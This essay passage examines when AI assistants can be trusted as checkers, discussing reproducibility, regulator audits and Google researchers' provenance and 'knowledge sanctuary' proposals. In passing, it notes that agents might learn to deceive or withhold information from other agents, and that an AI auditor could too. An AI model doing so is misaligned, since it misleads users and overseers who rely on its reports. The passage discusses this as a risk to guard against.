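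Reproducible results can make the other two conditions almost unnecessary. It hardly matters that Anthropic owns Claude and announced the discovery about the seeds itself, because Valsorda could run the procedure on his own computer. When people cannot reproduce a result, they have to rely on the other two conditions. A checker under different control mainly protects them against dishonesty, and a checker that makes different errors protects them against honest mistakes.

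The regulator's arrangement is the most promising of the three. Because the regulator runs the model on its own computers, no AI company can alter the model later. Staff can read the cases the model flags and decide for themselves. They can also hide some known incidents among the records to estimate how many the model overlooks. If it finds 45 out of 50, it probably misses about one in ten incidents of that kind.

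Even an AI that reads perfectly can find only what is in the records it is given. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one because the search left out a set of transcripts. A regulator needs people who can tell when something is missing and the legal power to demand complete records. AI would make such a regulator more productive, but it could not give the regulator that power or make a company fix a fault.

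### Google researchers' proposals

Marchal and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for assistants that people could rely on. They suggest an assistant could act as an "epistemic backstop", warning users about verification errors and misleading arguments as they come across them. It could also help a layperson meeting with a doctor, lawyer or broker by explaining jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions. The woman could use such an assistant to ask who had tested the agent and who had paid for the tests, but it would also need to point out its own maker's interest in the answer.

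An assistant would have to pass three tests to deserve the job of checking. The first is competence, which includes separating established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, keeping up as the facts change, and judging how reliable other AI agents are before passing on their reports.

The second test is falsifiability, which means the assistant should present its claims so that others can prove them wrong. On request, it would list its evidence and tools, show how much weight it gave to conflicting sources and state what would change its conclusion. This comes closest to what made the discovery about the seeds convincing. But, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story it produces afterwards. The evidence is therefore more useful than that account, because a person can open a cited document whether or not the assistant relied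 on it.

The last test is whether an AI behaves in ways people would consider virtuous in a human expert, such as telling the truth, being honest about the limits of its knowledge and being willing to revise its beliefs. This is the hardest test to check from outside. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents working with other agents might learn that the best way to reach a goal is to deceive them or withhold information. An AI auditor that worked alongside the systems it audited could learn this too.

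Marchal and colleagues also want technical records of where information came from. Each agent would carry credentials identifying its owner, version and main training data, and would sign what it produced, so that a reader could trace a claim back through several agents. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs and decide between them, keeping a log of its own. Such records would show when three apparently separate articles all relied on one press release. But they could also help governments or companies track people, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. And a signed record shows who made a claim, not whether the claim is true.

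"Knowledge sanctuaries" would protect collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people had vetted. Groups of libraries, universities and heritage organisations would keep them. These collections could break the feedback loop in which AI systems learn from one another's mistakes. They would help less with a security incident from last month, because it would not enter a collection until somebody had investigated it. Marchal and colleagues therefore call for more investment in journalists, academics, librarians and others who produce and preserve knowledge. Their plan depends on strong institutions, so it cannot easily make up for the decline of those institutions.

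Everyone who wrote the paper works for Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google sells an assistant, so it would benefit if more people saw assistants as trustworthy. Large companies could also afford credentials and audit trails more easily than small ones. However, some of the proposals would reduce Google's control over its own products. The paper proposes letting the public help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and keeping public logs of important model updates and retracted statements.

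### Trust that is hard to take back

The research group Forethought also works on AI tools for better reasoning. Writing for the group, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse proposed that AI could check facts and arguments, make forecasts and give wise advice. They hoped a forecasting system could build a strong record on questions with clear answers, and that people would then believe it on controversial ones.

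An assistant's track record is good evidence if the new questions resemble the old ones. It is weaker evidence if the assistant's maker has a stake in only a few of the answers. An assistant could be right about ten thousand elections, storms and football matches and still mislead people about its maker's safety record, and its earlier accuracy would make users less likely to check. The track record also covers only one model, and companies replace their models several times a year.

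A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter warned of "trust lock-in", in which the first dominant systems for filtering and ranking claims could become "proto-institutions" long before anyone recognised them as such. People would depend on them as they now depend on newspapers or regulators, without having decided how to hold them to account.

Trust may be hard to withdraw because people who check less take longer to learn that an assistant has become less reliable. Suppose a user checks one answer in 20, and an update raises her assistant's error rate from 2 to 10 per cent. If her checks never miss an error, she will catch one error per 200 answers on average. At ten questions a week, she would take nearly five months on average to catch the first, and she could not tell from a single error that the rate had risen.

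A person who stops trusting an AI assistant can switch to another the same day. Marchal and colleagues want AI knowledge systems to stay open to revision and free from control by any single company, and they think agents could help people move their data between services. Switching is harder for a regulator that has built its procedures around one AI checker and let its investigators go. It can stop relying on the checker only by hiring and training new investigators, and until then it may have nobody who can tell whether the checker's findings are wrong.
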